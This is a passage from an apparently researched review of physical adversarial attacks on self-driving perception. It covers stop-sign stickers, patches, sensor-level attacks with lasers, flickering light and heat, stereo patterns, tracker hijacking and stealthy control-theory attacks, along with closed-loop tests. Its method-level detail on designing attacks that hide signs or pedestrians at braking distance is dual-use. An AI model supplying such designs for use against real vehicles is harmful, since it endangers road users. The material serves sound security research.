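| The same method in many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Small steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classified correctly after they were printed and photographed. The most effective attack on digital files was the least effective after printing and photographing. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that this attack, which takes repeated small steps, finds subtler patterns that depend on exact combinations of pixel values. Choosing only images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence didn't help this attack, and its destruction rate rose to 87.5%.

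Fainter perturbations were less effective. With a budget of 2/255, the network correctly classified 68.6% of the photographed examples from the least-likely-class attack, compared with 71.6% of the photographed originals, so the attack had almost no effect. In separate tests on image files, changes of brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the examples from the first two attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the examples from the iterative attacks.

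### The objection from distance and angle

A moving car views a sign from changing distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this alone defeats the attack. They computed perturbations against YOLO, a standard object detector, allowing much larger changes to the image than usual. They printed the altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones.

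The second pair of figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the detector also missed most of the unaltered signs. A driving test by Lu and colleagues supports the objection better. They attached printed signs, somewhat smaller than real ones, to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In the one clear misreading, it labelled a sign "sports ball" in two frames and recognised it in the rest. They concluded that a majority vote over successive frames would be enough to protect the car.

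In one of their own tests, however, the fast gradient sign method became more effective with distance. The test used 30 signs, with perturbations computed against a separate sign classifier. The recognition rate for altered signs fell from 47% at 0.5 metres to 7% at 1.5 metres, while the rate for unaltered signs fell from 67% to 30%. These perturbations were coarser, so averaging removed less of them. None of the attacks had been designed to work from more than one position, and Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could build such an attack.

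### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that it was possible. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for one altered object x′ that works on average over all the conditions the attacker expects. It maximises

E over t from T of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

T is a range of transformations, such as rotations, changes of lighting and camera noise, t is one drawn at random, and E is the average over such draws. P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the network gives the attacker's chosen label y* after that transformation. The distance d measures how different the altered and original objects look after both are transformed, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

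This average can't be computed exactly, so the search draws a new batch of random transformations at each step and follows the average gradient. A detail that helps the attack from one angle and hurts it from another tends to cancel out. For solid objects, the transformation includes a simulation of how the surface would look from a given viewpoint.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern computed to make Inception v3 output "rifle", a label picked at random. They took 100 photographs while walking around it. The network labelled 82% "rifle", gave another wrong label to 16%, and classified 2% correctly. For a baseball with the target "espresso", it output the target label for 59% of photographs and the correct one for 10%. The network classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

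The turtle is stronger evidence against the objection about angle than against the one about distance. The optimisation allowed any rotation, but the largest camera distance was only 1.2 times the smallest. When a car approaches a stop sign from 50 metres to 10, the sign's width in the image grows fivefold. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. By their measure of colour difference, the average change was about 100 times as large for simulated solid objects as for flat images.

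### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested a wider range of distances on full-size road signs. Their optimisation also averages over conditions, but uses real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes, because simulation may miss some physical effects. It confines the perturbation to chosen areas of the sign and penalises colours that printers reproduce badly.

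The researchers attacked two small sign classifiers that they had built themselves, with full access to the weights. One distinguished 17 common American signs and classified 91% of test images correctly. The other used German signs, with American stop signs in place of German stop signs, and classified 95.7% correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if the network classified the stop sign as a particular speed limit sign.

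For the stationary test, the team photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres). For the drive-by test, they filmed from a car that approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame.

| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | American signs | 15 of 15 | 100% |
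| Stickers resembling written graffiti | American signs | 10 of 15 | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | American signs | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

A majority vote over frames would not have corrected these errors, because most of the frames were misclassified. But the researchers had cropped every picture to the sign by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the black and white stickers produced the chosen speed limit in 70% of cases on the first classifier and 60% on the second. The classifiers still mislabeled the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

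A car's software has to find the sign before it can read it, and these tests skipped that step. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply that drew on data from Eykholt's team, found that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors. About two months later, in December 2017, three of the four researchers who had seen no need to worry reported physical objects that misled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) called the result surprising, and they needed large perturbations to get it. Whether a misread or missed sign changes what a vehicle does depends on the rest of its software.

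### Patches and the price of visibility

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed region that may differ from its surroundings by any amount. According to Athalye and colleagues, Brown and colleagues used expectation over transformation to compute a small patch that produces a chosen label in any scene. The optimisation varies the background along with other conditions, so an attacker doesn't need to know what will be behind the patch.

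Posters, stickers and patches work through a camera largely because they change the image strongly. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a perturbation must be strong enough for the camera to register, so they made their stickers visible but disguised them as graffiti.

Perturbations that work through a real sensor may not need to be as visible as these experiments suggest. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) used a real printer and phone camera while searching for perturbations. At each step they printed the current images, photographed them and measured the network's loss on the photographs. To compute the next change, they assumed that brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph.

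Xu and colleagues tested six ImageNet photographs, five of which the network classified correctly when unaltered. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the network still classified three of the printed images correctly after ordinary projected gradient descent, and none after the new method. Duan and colleagues needed a much larger budget, 128/255, for a printed noise pattern, though Xu and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. The sample was very small, and markers on each page let software correct the perspective before classification. The result shows that a faint pattern can pass through a camera, but it does not show that the pattern would still work as a car approaches.

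They also tested patches in the CARLA driving simulator. A patch limited to 8/255 reduced a detector's average precision, a score that accounts for both missed and false detections, from 43.29% to 4.22%. An unrestricted patch reduced it to zero. The simulator's rendering software distorted the patch, but the test involved no printer or physical lens.

### Differences between sensors and eyes

An attacker can also use a signal that the sensor registers but people do not perceive. Such an attack may mislead the learned model, or it may only corrupt the sensor's data. One way to tell is to show the recorded image to a person. If the person still identifies the scene correctly, the model made the mistake. If the recording no longer shows the scene correctly, even a perfect classifier would fail, and training the network on altered images cannot restore the missing information.

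*Invisible Reflections* (2024) describes an attack that uses infrared laser reflections to target software that reads traffic signs. The attack relies on cameras without an infrared-blocking filter. In recordings where the sign stays legible, the attack misleads the model.

Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads an image row by row instead of all at once. If a lamp flickers too fast for people to notice, some rows record it on and others record it off, which leaves stripes across the picture. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attacks that used this effect to add adversarial stripes, erase objects or imitate traffic-light signals. The stripes mislead the model about a sign that people can still read, whereas erasing an object or changing the recorded colour of a traffic light falsifies the image itself.

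**Pulsed light against HDR.** Domeke and colleagues use pulsed light to attack high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, in which a camera takes several exposures of different lengths and merges them to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. The merging relies on the light staying steady between exposures. Pulses add more light to some exposures than to others, which can make the merged picture darker rather than brighter.

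The indoor tests covered seven cameras and compared the effect with that of steady light of the same measured strength. Half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro lost at least 80% of their brightness, as did 33.7% of those from a Wyze security camera. Other cameras produced brighter pictures or lost contrast in places. A camera without HDR also lost at least half the brightness in 27.0% of its frames, so HDR's merging of exposures does not explain the whole effect.

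Domeke and colleagues then tried the attack on a parked car running OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The area around a traffic cone darkened severely in 23.0% of frames. The display showed neither the green planned path nor the red blocked path that had appeared without the pulses, but the researchers could not tell from the test which part of the software was responsible. In simulation, the effect was strong only in low light and weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres. This attack degrades the sensor's output, since a person who saw only a blackened frame could not find the cone either.

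**Heat.** Thermal cameras detect infrared radiation from warm objects and help some vehicles and drones find people at night. *The Heat is On*, presented by Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues in February 2026, identifies three weaknesses in how these cameras form an image. One is in how they adjust contrast. The camera fits a wide range of measurements into 256 levels of grey, and when temperatures in the scene vary widely, this adjustment becomes nearly linear. If the scene spans 20 degrees, a pedestrian 10 degrees warmer than the background differs from it by 128 levels. If a hot object stretches the span to 200 degrees, the difference shrinks to about 13 levels, and the pedestrian fades into the background.

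The other two weaknesses create false objects. Thermal cameras regularly recalibrate their pixels, and heat present at that time can leave a shape in the image that appears minutes after the source has gone. Reflections inside the lens can also produce ghost images. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that the contrast weakness reduced the average precision of pedestrian detection by up to 50%, and 45% in models that combine thermal and ordinary cameras. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the attacks hid pedestrians in up to 100% of cases and created false obstacles in up to 91%.

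These attacks deceive the sensor, since when a detector reports a person-shaped patch of heat, its output matches its input. An earlier attack misled the detection model instead. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (2021), Zhu, Li and colleagues used a board of warm bulbs whose pattern kept a thermal detector from recognising the person. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, reports that the board lowered average precision by 34.5% in recorded video. It also notes that such patterns require less knowledge of the camera than attacks on its image processing, but more control over the scene.

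### False distances

A stereo camera estimates distance from two views. Software matches each point in the left image with the same point in the right one and measures the sideways shift between them, called the disparity. Then

distance = f · B / disparity

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the cameras. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.5 metres, an object 20 metres away has a disparity of 25 pixels. If its surface has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, disparities of 20 and 30 match almost equally well, and they correspond to distances of 25 and 16.7 metres.

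The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) reported that researchers tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and learned models and found this weakness in all of them. In a driving scenario, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, stressed that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker. The cameras record the pattern accurately, so the error occurs in the matching, and it is not limited to neural networks.

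Repeating a pattern is not always enough to fool the model. *DepthVanish* (2025) placed a simply repeated pattern on a patch 7 metres away, and the model estimated 7.1 metres. The paper's title refers to optimised "interval structures", which are more elaborate than plain repetition. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a hiding attack that covers an entire object with a computed texture so that its estimated depth blends into the background. When the researchers tested it with a full set of driving software, the software missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

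A second camera does not guarantee protection, even if the attacker can tamper with only one. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) showed that scratches on a transparent cover in front of one camera of a commercial stereo pair could corrupt the combined distance estimate while the other camera's view was clean. This attack requires access to the vehicle, unlike a pattern by the road.

Lidar measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses, so printed colours have little effect on its measurements. An attacker can change an object's shape instead, and researchers have optimised shapes that make a lidar detector miss the object. The sensor measures such a shape correctly, so the error occurs in the model. Sending false laser pulses back to the sensor is a different attack, because it adds points to the data where there is no surface.

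## How a feedback loop responds to a false measurement

The fourth premise is that the rest of the system does not correct a network's error. A control loop corrects for a crosswind because the wind moves the car and the sensor registers the movement. When the sensor reading is false, the loop's correction moves the car to the wrong place.

### The sensitivity relation

In lane keeping, let r be the target position across the lane, y the car's real position and m the measured position. With a measurement error n, m = y + n. The controller C turns the gap between r and m into steering, and the car P turns steering into a position. Let w be the displacement that wind and road slope would cause if nobody steered. Then

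y = PC(r − y − n) + w

and solving for y gives

y = T·r + S·w − T·n

where T = PC/(1 + PC) and S = 1/(1 + PC). Lecture notes by Schuster (2020), in *System Identification and Robust Control*, and by Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, call S the sensitivity and T the complementary sensitivity, because the two always add up to 1.

PC is the loop gain, the factor by which a signal grows in one trip around the loop. With a gain of 99, S is 0.01 and T is 0.99. A wind that would push an unsteered car 1 metre sideways moves the steered car 1 centimetre, but a measurement error of 0.5 metres moves it 49.5 centimetres. No controller can make both S and T small for the same signal, so a car that holds its position in a crosswind will also follow errors in its sensor's measurements.

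The target r and the measurement error n affect the car through the same transfer function T, so a controller that tracks its target well follows a false measurement equally well. Some controllers process the target separately, but the textbook chapter *Controller Design* shows that this changes only the response to r, not the response to n.

Suppose the camera software places the car 0.5 metres too far to the right. When the car is in the centre of the lane, the controller receives "0.5 metres right" and steers left until the measured error is zero, so the car settles 0.5 metres left of centre. A controller with an integral term must end up there if the loop is stable. As Åström argues, if the measured error settled at any other value, the integral term would keep growing and the steering would keep changing, so the car wouldn't have settled. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide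 has 0.8 metres on each side when centred, and this error leaves it 0.3 metres from the left line, while its log would show no deviation from the centre.

The loop's gain, T, depends on how fast a signal varies. It is typically 1 for a constant signal and close to zero for a very fast one, so the car follows slow errors and hardly responds to flicker. In a simple model, the car closes the measured gap with a time constant of one second. An error of 0.5 metres that lasts for one frame at 30 frames per second then moves the car 1.6 centimetres. The same error moves it 32 centimetres if it lasts one second, and 48 centimetres if it lasts three. A real car responds even less to a single frame, because steering has to change its heading before its position changes.

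Engineers often add a filter that smooths the sensor signal. The filter in *Controller Design* removes flicker, but it multiplies a constant signal by exactly 1, so a steady false reading passes through unchanged.

A slower loop would give people more time to notice an error, but some machines need a fast one. If small deviations grow like exp(at) when nothing corrects them, the loop must respond strongly to signals at a frequency of about 2a. For an upright rod one metre long, a ≈ 3.1 per second, so a robot that balances it has to act on measurements that change about once a second. For the X-29, an experimental aircraft that is unstable without constant correction, Åström's formula puts the peak of T at 1.6 or more, whatever the controller. At the frequency of that peak, an oscillating sensor error would produce an oscillation at least 60% larger than the error.

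### What exposes a loop and what protects it

The sensitivity relation describes a linear loop with a given error. In a vehicle, several other features can make an error more dangerous:

- **No review.** The controller acts on each measurement before a person could check it.
- **Many frames.** An attacker who needs only one success gets a new attempt with every frame. At 1% per frame, 67 independent attempts give a 49% chance of at least one success.
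- **Changed inputs.** A steering error moves the camera, and the new view may produce a larger error.
- **Thresholds.** Suppose that a car brakes fully when it is less than 1.5 seconds from a collision. If it approaches an obstacle at 10 metres per second from 16 metres away, it has 1.6 seconds. A distance estimate that is 1.2 metres too short makes that 1.48, and a small error causes a full stop.
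- **Little time.** A car with 0.8 metres of clearance that drifts sideways at 1 metre per second reaches the line in 0.8 seconds, before most drivers would react.

The vehicle's inertia also limits the effect of a brief error. As the car moves, its view of a pattern changes, so one that fools the network from 40 metres may fail from 20. Tracking software discards detections that don't persist.

Averaging readings from independent sensors reduces the effect of a false one, and comparing them can reveal it. If a car averages two estimates of its lane position and an attacker shifts one by 0.5 metres, the average moves by only 0.25 metres, and the two estimates now differ by 0.5 metres. Neither benefit applies if the same pattern misleads both sensors.

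### Sixty-seven frames of a stop sign

How much repeated views help depends on how the software combines them. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed stop signs from 45 metres away and put the braking distance at about 15 metres for a car travelling at 30 miles per hour. To stop in time, the car must therefore detect the sign within the first 30 metres. It covers that distance in about 2.2 seconds, or 67 frames at 30 frames per second.

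Suppose that an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, that each frame is independent, and that any three detections are enough to confirm the sign. The attack succeeds only if the detector finds the sign in zero, one or two of the 67 frames:

0.9⁶⁷ + 67 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶⁶ + 2,211 × 0.1² × 0.9⁶⁵ ≈ 0.03

An attack that works on nine frames out of ten therefore fails on 97% of approaches. At 20 miles per hour, the car brakes later and has about 129 frames, so the attack succeeds about once in 7,000 approaches.

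The confirmation rule matters as much as the number of frames. The trackers that Wang and colleagues describe require consecutive detections. If the software needs three in a row, ten scattered detections may never confirm the sign, and the same attack succeeds about 94% of the time. An attack that hides the sign in only half of the frames would still succeed less than 1% of the time. The rule filters out random false detections, but it also discards most of the evidence that an intermittently detected sign is real.

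Consecutive frames are also not independent, because they show almost the same scene. The table compares independent frames with two other cases. In all three, the attack hides the sign in 90% of frames on average.

| How frames are related | Attack succeeds if any three detections confirm the sign | Attack succeeds if three in a row are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3% | 94% |
| Same result within each block of 11 frames | 53% | 53% |
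| Same result in all 67 frames | 90% | 90% |

With blocks of 11, the car gets only about six independent looks at the sign, and the probability that all six fail is about 0.53 (0.9⁶). Correlation therefore greatly helps the attacker under the first rule, but moderate correlation helps the car under the second, because detections arrive in runs long enough to confirm the sign.

A block of 11 frames is plausible. *AdvSerial* (2026) attacked a pedestrian detector that used a simulated camera 4.5 metres above an intersection, and the detector missed people for a median of about 11 consecutive frames and a maximum of about 29. Long runs don't prove that misses are correlated across frames, because a detector that independently misses 90% of frames would also have runs of misses averaging ten frames.

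The attack's success also depends on whether its failures happen at random or always at the same distance. Suppose a pattern hides the sign in every frame from 45 metres down to 18, but in none from 18 to 15. It hides the sign in 90% of the frames overall, but the detector sees the sign six or seven times in a row over the last three metres of every approach, so the attack always fails under either rule. The average success rate per frame could be the same for a pattern that fails at random.

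### Why a false object is easier to create than a real one is to hide

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommended setting in which a tracker starts tracking an object after 0.2 seconds of detections and stops after 2 seconds of misses. At 30 frames per second, that is six consecutive detections to start and 60 consecutive misses to stop. The paper concludes that a hiding attack needs a success rate above 98%, since a single detection in 60 frames keeps the tracker following the object. *ControlLoc* (2024) repeats the figure.

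If frames are independent, an attack that hides an object in 98.3% of frames has only a 36% chance of hiding it throughout a given stretch of 60 frames. Raising that chance to 90% requires a success rate of 99.8% per frame. An attack that makes a false object appear can work with a much lower rate. If it produces a false box in the right place in half of the frames, it has about a 40% chance of doing so in six consecutive frames somewhere in a run of 67. The tracker may then keep the false object for two seconds after the last false detection.

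But the asymmetry depends on the settings. Wang and colleagues list a start threshold of four frames and a stop threshold of six for Baidu's Apollo driving software, and three and five for another open system, Autoware.AI. With a stop threshold of six, an attack that hides the object in 90% of frames has a 53% chance of deleting it in any given six frames. The software then restores the object only after detecting it in four frames in a row, which has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in any given four frames. The claim that a hiding attack needs a 98% success rate therefore doesn't hold for every vehicle.

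The rule for combining sensors can strengthen or reverse the asymmetry. If a car brakes when either its camera or its radar reports an obstacle, an attacker can create a false obstacle by misleading one of them but must mislead both to hide a real one. If the car brakes only when both report an obstacle, hiding a real one becomes easier than creating a false one. Designers may require agreement to avoid needless braking, but this makes missed obstacles more likely.

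Jia and colleagues also found an attack that exploits the car's tracker. It erases the true box around a vehicle and adds a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the shifted box to the existing object and estimates that the vehicle is moving sideways. The tracker uses a Kalman filter, which combines a predicted position with the new measurement, weighted by how noisy the engineer expects the detector to be. When the attack stops, the predicted position has moved so far that the real vehicle no longer matches it. The false track can persist for 60 frames, and the tracker takes six frames to start a new track for the real vehicle.

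Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 clips of recorded driving. It took two to three altered frames on average. With three, it succeeded nearly every time, whereas hiding the vehicle for three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time. One version moved a parked car's track into the road, and the other moved the track of a car ahead out of the lane. The first seems more dangerous because the false car can stay in the lane for two seconds, while the real car ahead disappears for only 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle at 30 miles per hour travels 2.7 metres. All the tests used altered video files, so they don't show that a printed patch could produce the shifted box at the right moment.

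Tracking offers little protection when the errors persist. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) altered images from the CARLA simulator by up to 8 brightness levels and ran four standard trackers on the results. The attack made the detector report many false boxes. With the detector YOLOv3, a score that combines detection accuracy with consistent identities fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. Using one fixed perturbation for every frame also degraded tracking, but less. Most of the false boxes it produced had labels such as "bird" or "chair", which Wu and colleagues note that driving software often discards because it mainly tracks vehicles.

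Newer trackers replace the Kalman filter with a learned memory, which can make errors last longer. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacked five of them by filling the memory with false objects and by breaking the links between a real object's successive positions. The trackers then confused one object with another more than ten times as often.

### Guarantees when the perception error has a bound

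Control theorists have proved that some loops stay safe with an imperfect network. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, studied a vehicle with known linear dynamics and a network that estimates its position from camera images. They assumed that the network's error is at most R₀ at the positions in its training data, and that within a radius ρ of those positions it grows by at most g for each metre of distance. If D is the vehicle's largest distance from the training positions, then

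error ≤ R₀ + g·D.

The controller determines how far an error can move the vehicle. Let D₀ be the distance the vehicle would reach with perfect measurements, and Φ the largest movement that an error of size 1 can cause, even if it varies over time in the worst way. Then

D ≤ D₀ + Φ · error.

Each inequality depends on the other, which is how an error can feed itself. Substituting the first into the second gives

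D ≤ (D₀ + Φ·R₀) / (1 − g·Φ)

as long as g·Φ is less than 1. The guarantee holds if this bound is no larger than ρ, because the vehicle then never leaves the region where the assumption about the network applies.

For example, if R₀ = 0.1 metres, D₀ = 0.3 metres, Φ = 2 and ρ = 1 metre, and the error grows by 0.2 metres per metre, the vehicle stays within 0.83 metres of its training positions and the guarantee holds. If the error grows by 0.45 metres per metre instead, the bound rises to 5 metres and the guarantee fails, and at 0.5 metres per metre there is no bound.

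A designer can reduce Φ, but only by tracking the planned path less closely, the same trade-off that S + T = 1 imposes. Dean and colleagues also proved that, for one class of systems, if the controller violates the limit on g·Φ, some network error with slope g makes the loop unstable. In their simulations, standard controllers drove the vehicle away from the training positions until perception failed, while controllers designed with the limit kept the vehicle close to those positions.

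The theorem does not cover adversarial patches. It assumes that the image depends only on the vehicle's position, so the same place always produces the same error. A patch changes the image without moving the vehicle. If someone proved that no patch adds more than 0.5 metres to the error, the same algebra would apply with R₀ = 0.6. But in the example, the bound would then rise from 0.83 to 2.5 metres, well outside the region where the guarantee holds.

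Later work relaxes some assumptions about the network but keeps this one. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) allows large, biased errors that vary with position, and trains a controller together with a certificate that the controller tolerates them. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) corrects the network's output while the system runs, but only for environmental factors that experts have listed in advance, and an attacker has good reason to choose a factor that isn't on the list.

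### Attacks that no detector can catch

Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, asked when an attacker can drive a system far from its target without being detected. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector's alarm rate during the attack exceeds its false alarm rate by more than ε. With ε = 0.01 and a false alarm rate of 5%, even the best detector would raise an alarm at most 6% of the time during the attack.

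The construction is simplest for a linear system, whose state x changes at each step according to

x′ = A·x + B·u + noise

where u is the control input. The attacker picks a tiny offset s and lets it evolve as the system would without control, so s′ = A·s. At every step, the attacker replaces all the sensor data, including the camera image, with what the sensors would report if the state were x − s. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

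(x − s)′ = A·(x − s) + B·u + noise.

The false state x − s obeys the same equation as a system that is not under attack. The controller keeps it near the target, and the data contain nothing unusual after the small initial jump. The real state is the false state plus the offset s. If A is 1.1, an offset of 1 millimetre grows to 1 metre in 73 steps, but if A is 0.9, the offset dies out and the attack fails. The theorem therefore requires an unstable system, where small deviations grow unless a controller corrects them.

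For nonlinear systems, the conditions are easier to meet when the controller returns the system to its target more quickly, because bringing the false state back to normal also removes the traces of the attack.

A car's position in its lane is a borderline case, because a small heading error moves the car sideways at a steady rate, not an increasing one. Khazraei and colleagues simulated lane keeping at 25 metres per second with a heading offset of 0.001 radians, a tenth of the typical noise in the heading sensor. The offset moves the car sideways by 2.5 centimetres per second, which would add up to 0.8 metres in about half a minute. In 1,000 simulated runs, two standard detectors raised alarms no more often than usual.

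The attacker in this theorem has far more power than someone with a printed pattern. The attacker knows the system's dynamics, can change the image by any amount, and can falsify the other sensors. Khazraei and colleagues say that physical tampering may not be able to produce such images, and suggest that an attacker could instead alter the camera's firmware or intercept a connection. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable.

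Newer papers change the assumptions about what the attacker or the defender knows. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) derives the best undetected attack on linear systems whose sensors reveal only part of their state. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) criticizes such results for relying on substantial knowledge of the target, and examines whether an attacker could learn an effective attack from recordings of normal operation alone. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) still assumes an all-knowing attacker, but gives the defender some sensors that the attacker can't falsify and uses them to expose the attack.

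Neither set of theorems fits a patch on the road. Dean and colleagues assume that the network's training data limits the error, which isn't true for a patch, but the attacker also can't redraw the whole scene 30 times a second. Closed-loop experiments are needed to find out whether the patch moves the car far enough to matter.

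## Tests on vehicles with separate perception and control

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested published stop-sign attacks in a closed loop, and the car never ran the sign. They reproduced three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) in five combinations with four object detectors. They printed the altered signs at full size and filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4. They then measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges.

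The researchers simulated the moving car. The driving simulator supplied the sign's position as a series of detections, and the researchers deleted some at random, at the rates they had measured on the road. The remaining detections went to a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot. The attacks' component-level success rates ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%. In ten runs for each combination at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph), the car never passed the stop line.

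### Why the hidden signs had no effect

The component-level figures are averages over all nine distance ranges, and most of the missed detections occurred at distances where a miss made no difference. The highest figure, 71.2%, is for RP2 against the detector YOLOv2. RP2 is Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method, adapted to object detectors.

| Distance to the sign | Frames in which YOLOv2 missed an unaltered sign | Frames in which it missed the attacked sign |
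|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5 to 10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10 to 15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15 to 20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20 to 25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25 to 45 m (four ranges) | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the nine ranges | 66.4% | 71.2% |

By this measure, an ordinary stop sign would have a "success rate" of 66.4%. Beyond 20 metres the detector missed nearly every sign, altered or not, and the average counts all of those misses as successes for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The attack made detection worse only within 10 metres, which is about the distance a car needs to stop from 25 mph under hard braking.

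The other detectors could find a sign from further away, but the attacks on them also weakened as the car approached. Between 15 and 20 metres, just before the braking point at 30 mph, YOLOv3 still found the sign altered by SIB in 90.4% of frames. In every run, the tracker confirmed the sign before the car reached its braking point.

This result depends on how hard the car can brake. Wang and colleagues also tested the FTE attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with different braking rates and tracker settings. The car never ran the stop sign when it braked at 6 metres per second squared. At 3.4 metres per second squared, it ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. Stopping from 35 mph takes about 36 metres at the lower rate, compared with 20 at the higher one, so the tracker has to confirm the sign from much farther away, where the attack is stronger.

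The simulator also decided each frame's result independently, whereas misses on a real road tend to come in runs.

### Designing the attack around the braking point

Wang and colleagues then changed two things about how the attacks were computed. Earlier attacks averaged over many sizes of the sign in the image and gave each size equal weight. A car driving at constant speed doesn't see the sizes equally often. If the sign has real width L, the camera has focal length f and the distance is D, the sign's width in the image is

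s = f · L / D.

The frames are evenly spaced in distance, so the share of frames in which the sign is about s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s². For example, there are four times as many frames with a sign about 40 pixels wide as with one about 80 pixels wide. The new attack weights the sizes accordingly.

The other change limits the attack to distances that affect whether the car stops. The range starts where the detector first finds an unaltered sign and ends at the minimum braking distance, since any later detection would be too late for the car to stop. Excluding shorter distances, such as 5 metres, can make the attack more effective within the range, for example at 25 metres.

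The table gives the share of runs in which the car failed to stop at the sign. It covers only combinations in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign.

| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The average violation rate is 72%, compared with zero for the original attacks. The new size weights alone produced violations in about 20% of runs and the restricted range alone in about 28%, so most of the gain came from using both. At 35 mph, the attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. At 25 mph, the car could brake as late as about 10 metres from the sign, and the attack almost always failed between 10 and 15 metres. Even the 10% in the table required an extra loss term that smooths the pattern.

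The attacker needs to know the car's braking distance and the detector's range, but not the exact tracker settings. The attacks were also white-box, computed on the same detectors that the simulated car used.

The negative result for stop signs doesn't extend to pedestrians, who were easier to hide. Wang and colleagues put a published adversarial T-shirt pattern into real video of a pedestrian and ran the resulting detection rates through the same simulator. The original pattern, which didn't account for braking or tracking, caused a collision in 47% of runs on average. The redesigned version raised this to 82%.

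An attacker can also target the tracker instead of trying to outlast it. The shifted-box attack of Jia and colleagues succeeded with a single altered frame in 50% of cases with one common setting of the Kalman filter and in 30% with another. Moving a parked car's track into the road took fewer frames than moving the track of the car ahead out of the lane. As a vehicle approaches a parked car, the parked car drifts towards the edge of the image, so a false movement towards the centre contradicts its real motion and the tracker loses the real car sooner. The test included no planner or controller after the tracker, so it supports only part of the fourth premise.

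### Hidden signs and production cars

The research group at the University of California, Irvine, next tested hiding attacks on four commercially sold car models from 2023 and 2024. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They name five candidates, made by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but under an agreement with the manufacturers they do not reveal which four they used.

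Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits (one did both), which gave five functions to attack. The researchers had no access to the cars' networks, so they computed RP2, SIB and FTE patterns on two public detectors and relied on them transferring to the cars. They tested 30 combinations in total, driving past each printed sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

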